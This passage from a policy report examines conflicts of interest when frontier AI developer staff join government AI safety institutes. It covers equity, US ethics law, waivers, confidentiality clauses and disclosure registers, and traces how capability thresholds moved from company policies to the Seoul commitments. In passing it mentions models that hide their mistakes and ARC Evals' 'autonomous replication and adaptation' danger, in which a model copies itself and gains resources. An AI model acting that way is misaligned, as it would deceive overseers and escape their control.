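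The lawyers applied this test to an imaginary employee of a large, publicly traded company. In December 2024 the company granted him shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, provided only that he remains its employee. In January 2026 he began a year in government on unpaid leave. Four of the twelve instalments vest during that year. If the whole grant were worth $900,000, he would receive $300,000 while he was a federal official.

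The office concluded that the arrangement would not necessarily violate section 209. The employee had earned the shares before his government service, and they would have vested in the same way during any other kind of leave. A new grant during the posting could be illegal, as could giving staff on government leave better benefits than staff on comparable leave. The office also advised companies to make any discretionary share awards before deciding whom to nominate, so that an award cannot serve as a reward for going into government.

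This reasoning would apply poorly to a researcher lent by a developer to the US centre. OPM told the lawyers to assume that participants would stay out of every matter affecting their own company and would work on separate technology projects rather than make policy. The lawyers also imagined a company for which the host agency was one customer among many, whereas the centre deals mainly with a few developers. The opinion does not cover the special problems of start-up shares or executive pay packages, and OpenAI was still privately held when the office issued it.

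Critics have focused on the assumption about recusal. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that someone with AI shares who advised on AI "would have been a no-go" in his time there. He doubted that recusal would be easy without knowing what the managers would do. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government, having pushed out thousands of its own technologists, was replacing them with people who might still be beholden to another employer. Kupor answered in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) that "we can deal with the ethics issues" and that movement between government and industry ought to be easier. His case is stronger for a manager who replaces an old payroll system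 than for one who helps an agency choose an AI model.

### Who has actually been lent

No secondment from a frontier developer to UK AISI or the US centre is publicly documented. One may still have occurred, because public descriptions of the two bodies' staff list previous employers but do not identify people on loan. The known cases are in other parts of government.

The most senior of these appointments were in the US Army Reserve, which in June 2025 commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The Army expected about 120 hours of service a year from each, so they could keep their company jobs. In the same month, the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200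 million. No public evidence connects the contract with Weil's commission, but an officer who also worked for the contractor would have to stay out of such decisions. The four were appointed to advise on military technology and had no role in testing frontier models for the public.

In Britain the best-documented secondments come from organisations close to the AI industry. In an investigation for openDemocracy, *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, Shone (2026) found that the institute had hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and then seconded them straight back to the same job. Shone calls this a potential loophole in the rules meant to stop former officials from lobbying old colleagues. The British AI company Faculty and the Ellison Institute of Technology had also placed staff in the science and technology department.

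Another member of the Blair institute's staff wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan during an 11-month secondment. People tend to describe their own work generously on LinkedIn, so this is weak evidence of how much he influenced the plan. But it suggests that secondees can work on national AI policy, not only on the kind of separate technical project that OPM described to the Justice Department.

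### Company-funded and foundation-funded fellows

In 2025 Meta gave $1 million for AI specialists to spend a year building tools for the British government. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, ran the scheme and placed the fellows in the science and technology department. One fellow, Shan Luo, is a reader in robotics at King's College London. The largest problem with a secondment is that the person has a job at the company to return to, and Luo had no such job at Meta.

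The funder still has an interest in the subject. The fellows were to build tools with open-source models such as Meta's Llama 4, according to City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line*. Meta (2025) argued that open models would free the government from dependence on closed systems from overseas companies. A government has good reasons to want that, particularly for translating secret documents on its own computers. But the argument also favours Meta over rivals that sell access to closed models, and even a fellow entirely independent of Meta could spend the year showing how useful open models are.

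Foundation funding raises a similar question in the United States. Foundations can pay for postings under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act by giving money to the university or non-profit that lends the person. The best-known AI programme is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its main funder has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

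In October 2023 Politico reported that critics feared Horizon's fellows were steering Washington's attention towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as bias. They also thought that rules aimed at preventing catastrophe, such as licences for advanced models, might protect the leading developers from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices choose and direct the fellows, and that its funders have no say in selecting or placing them.

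If Horizon's description is right, critics are wrong that a donor can place a chosen person in a chosen office. Their complaint about emphasis still partly stands, since a programme for people worried about advanced AI will attract such people without instruction from the donor. But congressional offices have small budgets, and without fellows they may have to rely on company lobbyists for technical explanations. An office that takes a free fellow should at least tell the people it deals with who pays the fellow's salary.

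### A secondee and her employer's unreleased model

Research funders have long borrowed staff, because the academics who understand a field best often want grants in it. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds British university research, brings in academics who keep their university posts. Its published framework for executive secondees divides the work into three levels.

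At the first, which covers broad strategy, they take part fully once they have declared their interests. At the second, which covers the strategy for a field such as AI, they can contribute expertise but stay out of formal decisions that could benefit themselves, their institutions or their collaborators, or appear to do so. At the third, which covers the design and award of particular grants, EPSRC keeps them out of the decision and the work that influences it, though they may still check whether the wording of a funding notice in their field is clear. Meeting minutes record any interests declared and what EPSRC did about them.

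Suppose a developer lends a safety researcher to an institute for 12 months, with a written right to return. In the fifth month, the developer submits an unreleased model for testing. The head of testing wants her to lead the evaluation because she knows the developer's systems better than anyone else there.

She should refuse, and the institute should not have asked. An evaluation of one company's model resembles awarding a particular grant, so EPSRC's third level is the right comparison. She should not choose or run the tests, grade the results or comment on the draft report. As well as keeping her out of the meetings, the institute should close the files to her, and her employer should not discuss the submission with her.

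Recusing a secondee from work on her employer's model may exclude someone who knows that it behaves badly under certain conditions, which is what the institute wants to find out. But that knowledge probably belongs to her employer, and her duty of confidentiality may stop her from sharing it. The institute should instead put its questions to the developer's official contact and keep a record of the answers.

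Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when a secondee tests rival models than when she tests her employer's own. Suppose a developer's employee is seconded to a government institute that plans eight pre-release tests that year, two for each of four developers. If she avoids only her employer's models, six tests remain. In each of those, she would see a competitor's unreleased product a few months before going back to work against it, and a harsh finding might help her employer. A competitor could reasonably refuse to let her near its model, and if all three did, she could work on none of the eight tests.

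She can still write general testing software and try it on models that anyone can download. She can teach colleagues to read the long records that AI agents produce, and explain how a developer's release process usually works, as far as her confidentiality duties allow. She can also advise on hiring. When the institute revises the methods it applies to every company, EPSRC's second level suggests that she may contribute ideas while somebody else decides. A colleague from another background should still review her proposals for bias from habit.

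EPSRC's method works better for a research council than it would for an institute. A council funds many universities and subjects, so an academic who avoids her own field can still do most of the council's work. An institute deals with only a few developers, and it wants a secondee's skills for work on their unreleased models. Testing frontier models is also becoming an enduring public service function, and the Victorian Public Sector Commission in Australia advises departments not to give such functions to secondees from professional services firms, because it assumes they have "an ongoing loyalty" to their firm.

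An institute that wants someone to lead evaluations should therefore hire that person outright, or borrow one from a university or non-profit that has no model to submit for evaluation. If it borrows from a developer, the agreement should list the files the secondee may not see and the work she may do, and name the manager who decides doubtful cases. This should be settled before she arrives. The agreement should also keep her off new confidential work in the last months of the posting, because she will soon return to the company and has little time left to use what she learns for the government.

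## Handling shares, confidentiality duties and recusal in office

A researcher who resigns from a developer to join an institute may still own shares in the developer. The institute should settle what happens to those shares before she begins any testing. She first declares her interests, and an ethics official then decides what she must sell and which decisions she must stay out of. The institute publishes as much of the outcome as it can. The arrangement is reopened if her interests or duties later change.

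The declaration she made as a candidate now needs more detail. It should list share options, promised shares, unpaid bonuses and any agreement that limits what she may say about a former employer. It should give the number of shares as well as their value, because a private company's valuation can rise by more than half between funding rounds.

Family holdings belong in the declaration too. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* explains that US law treats shares owned by a spouse or minor child as the official's own. If a spouse only draws a salary from a developer, the conflict is narrower, and criminal law bars the official from matters that would affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits.

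### Ian Hogarth's agreement

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British government's AI taskforce in June 2023 and stayed on as it became UK AISI. He remained a general partner at the venture capital firm Plural. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he held shares in four companies that fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He agreed with the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, that he would not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work.

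| Company | Within the taskforce's scope? | What happened to the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Yes | Arrangements to prevent any personal gain |
| Faculty | No | Sold anyway |

Hogarth sold at prices calculated as of June 2023, when he became chair, not the day of sale, so he could not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, including his own decisions. Any later rise in value went to the buyers. If a company's value doubled before the sale, the buyer got the shares for half of what they were worth. DSIT does not name the buyers, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone close to Hogarth benefited. The method also works best when prices rise, because few buyers would pay the June 2023 price for shares that had since fallen.

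Under the agreement, he would also stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and he would not share non-public information from the role with his outside interests. At Plural, he would take no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He would also avoid any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

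These restrictions on his work at Plural matter as much as the share sales. The chair of a testing body may learn that a company's product is unsafe, or unexpectedly good, well before other investors do. A chair who also invests could use that knowledge without influencing a test.

DSIT mentions no recusal from decisions about which models to test. Selling the Anthropic shares made such a recusal less necessary, and because the price was fixed, Hogarth could not gain from a rise in their value while he waited to sell. But DSIT gives no sale dates, so the public cannot tell how long he chaired the body while still holding the shares.

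The department disclosed his company directorships, his position as chair of Phasecraft and his wife's job running a carbon-removal start-up. It did not disclose the size of any holding or how the Stability AI arrangement works, and it identified only one of his out-of-scope investments, Faculty, as such. Readers can see that the department applied a test of relevance, but they don't have enough information to apply it themselves.

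The disclosure also came late. DSIT first published the declaration on 18 October 2024, about 16 months after Hogarth's appointment. By then the taskforce had become an institute and had begun testing models. The agreement may have worked well in private during those months, but developers and the public had no official list to check it against.

### What US law forbids

American rules are more detailed and deal mostly with what an official owns now rather than where she used to work, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*. Three of the rules matter most to someone who arrives from a developer.

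| Rule | When it applies | What the official must avoid | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 208 of the federal criminal code | She, or someone whose interests count as hers, has a financial interest | Particular matters that would directly and predictably affect that interest | As long as the interest lasts |
| One-year rule | She worked for the company within the past year | Matters in which the company is a party, if a reasonable person would question her impartiality | One year after she resigns |
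| Two-year rule | Her former employer made her an extraordinary payment of more than $10,000 as she left for government | Matters in which that employer is a party | Two years |

Section 208 is the strictest, because a deliberate breach can lead to prison. It applies to "particular matters", which may concern one company, such as a test of its model, or a small, identifiable group, such as a testing rule for frontier developers. Section 208 does not cover broad policies that affect the whole economy.

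The one-year rule covers less work because it applies only to matters that involve specific parties, and the agency can authorise an exception. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), the regulation that contains the rule, gives the example of a Labor Department employee who helps to draft workplace safety legislation. Her spouse works for a large company that would have to pay more under the new law, but she may keep working on it because the legislation affects all employers of five or more people. By the same reasoning, a former OpenAI researcher with no remaining financial ties could spend her first week in government helping to write a testing standard for every developer. The rule therefore does nothing about bias from habit, which is most likely to affect that kind of work.

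An agency considering an exception weighs the importance and sensitivity of the matter, how much discretion the official would have, and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. An official's reputation for honesty is not a relevant factor under the regulation. It gives the example of a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, who has just left a brokerage house. The agency may have to keep him out of an insider-trading investigation of that firm but could let him review one of its routine filings. An institute could similarly distinguish between grading a test of dangerous capabilities and arranging access to a model.

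The Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns at the US centre. It could instead have used this procedure to keep him out of Anthropic matters for a year, or to authorise his work on some of them.

The regulation also covers ties outside its formal categories. In one example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a new jet engine, and his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee has no listed relationship with the company, but he would be right to think that people might question his impartiality. Many AI safety researchers have shared offices, houses or research grants with people at the companies they might test, so an institute also needs a way for staff to raise such informal ties.

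American officials recuse themselves by not taking part in a matter. Most need not file a written statement, although the Office of Government Ethics advises that a written record is often prudent. An institute should require one, because testers share code, chat channels and document folders, and a colleague who does not know about a recusal may send the recused official results she is supposed to avoid.

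### A $2 million holding in OpenAI

Suppose a researcher leaves OpenAI for the US centre with vested shares worth $2 million at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors accepted that figure, her holding would grow in proportion:

$2 million × ($1,400 billion ÷ $852 billion) = about $3.29 million

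This ignores dilution, the reduction in each existing owner's percentage when a company issues new shares. Her paper gain of $1.29 million would be more than six times UK AISI's highest salary. At the new valuation, a 1% change in OpenAI's value would change the value of her shares by about $33,000. She might never think about this while grading a test, but readers of the test report couldn't be sure of that.

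An official who still holds shares in the private AI developer she used to work for probably could not sell them quickly. The shares do not trade on an exchange, and company agreements often restrict who may buy them and when. Staff commonly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets approved investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The company can decide who takes part. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI had dropped policies that could have put former employees at a disadvantage in such sales. If the official needs her old employer's permission to sell, she has a reason to stay on good terms with it until the sale is complete.

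Until then, section 208 keeps her out of OpenAI matters. It may also keep her out of some matters involving competitors, if the decision would directly and predictably affect OpenAI. A decision on a contract both companies are bidding for clearly would. A safety test of a rival's model is less clear, because a bad result might send customers to OpenAI or make them more cautious about every developer. An agency with few other testers will be tempted to read the rule narrowly, but it would be wiser to keep her off such tests until she sells.

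A stock-market listing would give her a public price and many possible buyers, although employees usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell. It would also make her shares eligible for the small-holding exemption, which lets officials act despite owning a modest amount of publicly traded stock but does not cover private shares of any value. The limit is $15,000 in a matter that involves specific parties. In matters that affect a whole industry, the total may reach $50,000 across the affected companies, and the Office of Government Ethics (2002) adopted the same level for sector funds. Even after a listing, our researcher would have to sell more than 99% of her $3.29 million holding before she could work on a test of an OpenAI model.

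A researcher usually forfeits her unvested equity when she resigns. The Office of Government Ethics treats restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares, as a potential conflict from the day the developer grants them, even before they vest, but the conflict ends once she forfeits them. Resigning therefore resolves the problem of her unvested equity, at considerable cost to her, but she still has the shares she already owns to deal with.

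A developer might offer to speed up vesting so that she can sell the shares instead of losing them. If this happens after she enters government, it could amount to illegal outside pay for her official work. A benefit of more than $10,000 could also trigger the two-year rule, whether it comes before or after she enters. Ethics officials first ask whether the company was following an existing plan or regular practice that treats people leaving for government no better than others. An earlier payment for equity that has already vested does not raise the same problem, because she was entitled to the money anyway.

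The researcher could also keep her unvested equity by taking leave instead of resigning, as experienced managers on US Tech Force may do. OPM has argued that making recruits forfeit such stock would be "unworkable", because nearly anyone it might hire from the private sector has a good deal of it. In a March 2026 opinion, the Justice Department accepted that continued vesting need not count as illegal pay. But the equity remains a financial interest under section 208, and the small-holding exemption does not cover stock units, even in a listed company. A manager on leave from OpenAI would therefore have to avoid OpenAI matters for the whole posting.

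Tax is another reason for officials to delay a sale. A federal employee who must sell to comply with ethics rules can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax. According to the office's *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, the employee must obtain the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into permitted investments. If our researcher had acquired her $3.29 million of shares for almost nothing, a 20% federal tax would be about $657,000. Special government employees cannot use this relief, so a part-time adviser who sold would owe the tax right away.

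Under an agreement like Hogarth's, the researcher would have received the $2 million her shares were worth at the start, and the buyer would have gained the other $1.29 million. That would remove her interest in OpenAI's growth more completely than an ordinary sale later, but it would also make the job much less attractive. A fairer version might let her give the later gain to a charity she does not control, so that it at least would not go to an unnamed investor.

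### David Sacks's waivers

An American official may keep a conflicting investment if the government grants a waiver. The official who appoints her must first find that the investment is too small to be likely to affect her work. The Office of Government Ethics says agencies will generally consider a waiver only if no exemption resolves the conflict and neither recusal nor a sale is reasonable.

David Sacks, President Trump's first AI and crypto czar, was an unpaid special government employee who received two waivers while keeping his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. In the crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, White House counsel David Warrington cleared him to work on general measures for the digital-asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*. The other waiver covered AI. Connie Loizos's article *David Sacks and the blurred lines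 of government service* dates it to June, while the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both waivers to March.

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. He also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The waivers described the remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his government service.

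That finding is hard to assess from outside. A holding may be a small part of a rich man's assets and still be worth millions, and 400 small interests in the same industry will often rise or fall together. Members of the Senate Banking Committee complained in a letter that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody could verify the facts behind the crypto waiver. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks's spokeswoman told the New York Times that the account of a conflict of interest was false and that government service had cost him money.

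His status as a special government employee was also in doubt. Senator Warren's office (2025) argued in September that such employees have looser ethics rules because of the 130-day limit on their work. Any day of more than trivial work counts towards the limit, paid or not. Someone who leads national policy on a fast-moving technology may find it hard to stop after 130 days, and the case for looser rules weakens with each day he works.

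Hogarth and Sacks were both investors who stayed at their firms while holding public posts. Hogarth gave up his financial stake in every company his department judged to be directly in scope, while the White House let Sacks keep many related investments. The US government was more open about its reasoning, though. It set this out in an 11-page crypto waiver, which the press was able to criticise soon after Sacks took office. DSIT's declaration is much shorter and gives little explanation of why an investment counted as in or out of scope.

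A waiver is easier to defend for a specialist who has one small holding she cannot sell and does work nobody else can do. Sacks had a broad portfolio and a broad job, a combination that makes recusal impractical and a waiver least convincing. The government could have asked him to sell more, or given the AI role to someone with fewer investments.

### What former staff may tell the government

Most developers' contracts contain a duty of confidentiality that continues after an employee leaves, even if she sells her shares. It may prevent her from telling an institute about an unreleased model, a training method or the result of an internal test. Some agreements also contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. This can cover opinions based entirely on public information, so in principle an official who signs a critical test report could breach it.

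OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 show how equity can strengthen confidentiality duties. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, declined to sign even though he expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth.

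Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not do so, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement promise unless it bound both sides. The threat may still have had an effect while it lasted, because an official who believed that a frank remark could cost her $2 million would have had a strong reason to keep quiet.

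The release did not end confidentiality duties, and people who had negotiated mutual agreements remained bound by them. Since January 2026, California law has barred large developers from using contracts to stop employees who manage serious safety risks from reporting certain catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. An older federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law.

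These protections leave out much of what an institute would like to know. A model that sometimes hides its mistakes, or a safety test that the company cut short, may not break any law or pose an immediate catastrophic danger. UK AISI is also not a US federal authority, so a researcher who moves there from San Francisco cannot assume that the California statute covers what she tells her new colleagues.

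The institute should ask to see any exit agreement before the researcher starts. If she may not show it, she can ask the developer for permission. If a clause would limit her official work, the institute can ask the developer to confirm in writing that it will not treat her advice to government, or her part in a published report, as a breach. If the developer refuses, the institute can give the affected work to someone else. Her new colleagues should not press her for secrets, since developers who expect a former employee to disclose their methods may give the institute less access.

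### Publishing interests

The EU has gone further than Britain in publishing the interests of technical advisers. Its scientific panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office on enforcing the AI Act. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Throughout their two-year term, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from any employment or contract with a provider that could affect their independence. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) also applied this requirement at the time of application.

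The regulation does not mention shares in this definition. A former employee with a large vested holding might have no continuing contract with the company but still gain from a lenient opinion. She would have to declare the holding and any relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks. An earlier draft would have required appointees to have no conflicts of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The narrower final rule makes it easier to appoint people who understand the industry, but it relies more on accurate and complete declarations.

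Past employment at an AI developer does not bar people from serving on the European Commission's scientific panel on AI. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, among the members. The Commission publishes biographies and declarations of interest for all 60 members, so readers can examine these connections. Most members work in universities, but that does not rule out industry influence. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned the Commission that AI companies had invested heavily in academia as an indirect way to influence regulators.

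In Britain, the former science department's registers covered board and committee members and people appointed directly by ministers (DSIT, 2024), so the public can see Hogarth's declared interests but not those of the people who design and grade UK AISI's tests. The research funder ARIA publishes a register that includes its programme directors as well as its board (ARIA, 2026). Programme directors influence how the agency spends its money, much as the leaders of an institute's test teams influence its findings.

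The dispute over Faculty shows why private declarations do not satisfy everyone. Matt Clifford, then an AI adviser to the prime minister, and Saul Klein, who also held a post connected with DSIT, both owned shares in Faculty. DSIT said that they had declared all relevant conflicts to the permanent secretary. Someone then requested full copies of the declarations and the correspondence about them under the Freedom of Information Act. Clifford later sold his shares, as DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) notes. Publishing the interests promptly would have answered the basic question without a formal request.

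A public register of every tester would include the names, finances and former employers of some people who study cyber attacks and biological weapons, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. Staff on civil service pay might also resent publishing details that their better-paid former colleagues keep private. The US centre is so small that even an anonymous entry could identify someone.

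The best disclosure rules would reveal more about staff with more influence. The institute should name directors, chief scientists and test team leaders, and list their relevant holdings in broad value bands, their employers over the past five years and their recusals. For everyone else, it could publish totals, such as how many technical staff worked for a tested developer in the past two years and how many still hold equity in one. Each published test report could then state whether anyone with a declared interest in the company took part. These disclosures would give readers the information they need to judge the report while protecting junior testers' privacy. Members of international delegations raise further disclosure questions because they answer to other governments as well as their own.

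A register is worth having because a competitor or former colleague who spots an omission can report it. That works only if the institute publishes it before the important decisions, not 16 months afterwards. A register cannot correct a bad decision about what someone should sell, and it will not cover friendships or habits of thought.

### When circumstances change

An agreement can go out of date without anyone breaking it. A developer may list its shares, an official may marry someone who owns equity, or the institute may start testing a company that was previously out of scope. EU panel members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change, and an institute should require the same. It should also review every agreement at a fixed interval, perhaps every six months, because people forget old share options and do not always notice that a new project affects them. It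 should review an official's interests before assigning her to a new model.

Under section 208, a company's financial interests count as an official's own once she is negotiating for a job there, so she must recuse herself from matters affecting the company even before she accepts an offer. Separate rules limit what she may do after she leaves office.

A new board seat has the same effect. When Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation while still advising the US government, the Foundation's financial interests began to count as his under section 208. The Office of Government Ethics applies this rule even to nonprofits and unpaid positions, so his recusal from OpenAI matters had a legal basis. He also stayed out of all model evaluations, which spared him from having to argue that a test of a competitor's model would not affect OpenAI. He continued to give the government general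 advice but no longer helped with the work it had originally hired him to do.

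## How former developer staff shape a state's position in international talks

Ethics rules that bar an official from work on her former employer's model do little to limit her work on an international agreement, because such agreements normally cover every frontier developer. Her influence will depend on how many of her colleagues can follow the technical argument.

### From a test result to an agreed text

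For example, an institute might test an unreleased model on a simulated break-in to a company's network and find that it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts (30%). The foreign ministry, preparing for talks on when developers should add safeguards, might then ask the institute what the country should propose.

Whoever chooses what a government AI institute tests also influences what the state raises in international talks. If the institute has results on cyber attacks, its briefing for the talks will probably be about cyber attacks. A former developer employee may have chosen that problem because her old company ranked it highly. Surveillance and job losses can then be left out of the talks without anyone arguing against them, because the institute has no evidence about them.

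Someone then has to define a dangerous result. A model that succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%, scores below a threshold of "succeeds more often than not". But a real attacker can try again, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five at that rate is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Twenty attempts are also too few to establish that the model is below the threshold, since the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 54%. One adviser could accurately tell ministers that the model appears to be below the threshold, and another that an attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed.

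The briefing reduces all this to a page or two for people who will not read the test report. Its author often also supplies draft wording. Other departments tend to amend a draft rather than start again, so a phrase the author chose quickly can remain after several rounds of comments.

Next, the departments have to agree. A business ministry may want to protect a domestic company, and an intelligence agency may object to revealing what the institute can detect. The technical adviser judges what is feasible. If she tells a meeting that nobody can reliably measure some behaviour, the proposal that depends on measuring it will probably be dropped, because few people present could contradict her. A good chair asks whether she means that the science does not exist, that the test would be expensive, or only that her old employer never tried it.

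In the United States, other agencies can question a finding before it becomes a diplomatic position. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, their evaluators may take part in the US centre's tests and regularly comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

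The delegation's instructions set out what to seek, what to accept instead and what to refuse, and an adviser in the room helps apply them under time pressure. For example, another country might propose replacing "a model that can carry out a cyber attack" with "a model that is likely to cause one". The head of the delegation has a few minutes to ask the adviser whether the change matters. It matters because the likelihood of an attack depends on how criminals behave as well as on what the model can do, and the institute's test measures only the model. The adviser cannot accept or reject the change herself, and other governments may still bargain the sentence down to "appropriate safeguards".

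### The institutes as diplomats

International work was part of the AI safety institutes' purpose from the start. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists cooperation as a core function of the British, American and Japanese bodies, alongside research and standards. It argues that the institutes' technical knowledge and state backing help them bring countries to agreement. The three bodies had no regulatory powers, so an international text was one of the few ways their staff could influence what developers promised to do.

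UK AISI's part in the summits is known mainly from its own staff. Irving lists diplomacy among the subjects he advised on, and he joined the British delegation at the Seoul summit in May 2024, a month after he started at the institute. In his recruitment piece, he credits the institute with a central role in the discussions and commitments at both Bletchley Park and Seoul. This may be generous, because the institute was only just being set up at the time of the Bletchley summit, and its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, had done the preparation. Irving does not describe the advice he gave in Seoul.

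Technical staff in the international network of institutes can influence talks before ministers begin negotiating. When members agree on how to test an AI agent, they also decide which kinds of failure will produce comparable evidence. If ministers later negotiate about agents, that evidence will be the easiest for them to use.

The US centre belongs to the same network, but the US Department of Commerce has directed it both to resist foreign regulation and to serve as industry's main contact. A developer that dislikes a testing rule proposed abroad can therefore complain to the same small body that will argue the US position. Former developer staff may make that conversation easier, but the centre would have the same instructions without them.

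The White House plans to take over three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA reported in October 2026 that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the move. The shorter reporting line could get worrying test results to the president's advisers faster, but it could also expose the testers to political pressure sooner.

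### Capability thresholds, from company policy to Seoul

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add protections. For example, a company might promise to guard a model much more closely once the model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Governments can agree on what should happen at that point even if they disagree about when such a model will arrive.

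Anthropic published the first full policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. The company promised to pause training if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place.

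ARC Evals, the team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR, published a general version a week later. The team asked each developer to specify which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved.

On 27 October 2023 the British science department, DSIT, listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It offered the practice to developers as an option, not a legal requirement. At Seoul, on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had coordinated. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement.

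| Text | What triggers action | What should follow | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A defined level of dangerous capability | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training | The company |
| ARC Evals, September 2023 | Capabilities beyond what present protections can handle | A pause until protections improve | Each developer |
| DSIT, October 2023 | A "risk threshold" fixed in advance | Pre-agreed safeguards, with preparations to pause | Each developer |
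| Companies at Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risk that would be "intolerable" unless mitigated | Mitigation or, in the extreme, no development or deployment | Each company, with input from trusted actors such as home governments |
| Ministers at Seoul, May 2024 | Risk that would be severe without mitigation | Further work on shared proposals | Governments, working with companies and others |

Some of the wording clearly came from the earlier proposals. DSIT's term "responsible capability scaling" adds one word to ARC Evals' "responsible scaling". The ministers' statement also names "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a danger, a phrase diplomats are unlikely to have come up with independently. ARC Evals had used it in 2023 for a model's ability to gain resources, copy itself and adjust to new obstacles.

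But by the time of the Seoul commitments, the trigger had changed from what a model can do to how much risk it poses. A model that can help to design a pathogen but runs only on a locked internal server has crossed a capability threshold, though its owner could argue that the risk is still tolerable. The Seoul commitments allow companies to consider safeguards and the deployment setting when they define a threshold, which leaves more room for judgement. The change also answered a criticism from Simeon Campos, of the risk-management group SaferAI, who had complained in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies did not specify an acceptable level of risk. This change suggests that former developer staff did not simply carry a company's text into government.

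Several developers wrote similar policies between the two summits. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul commitments. The next table lists the texts alongside the job moves of people associated with the idea.

| Date | Text | Staff move or advisory role |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | British taskforce's first progress report | Christiano joins the taskforce's advisory board; ARC Evals becomes a partner |
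| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal | |
| About autumn 2023 | | Jade Leung moves from OpenAI to the British government |
| 27 October 2023 | DSIT's paper | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | |
| April 2024 | | Irving joins UK AISI; Christiano joins the US centre |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul commitments and ministers' statement | Irving attends with the British delegation |

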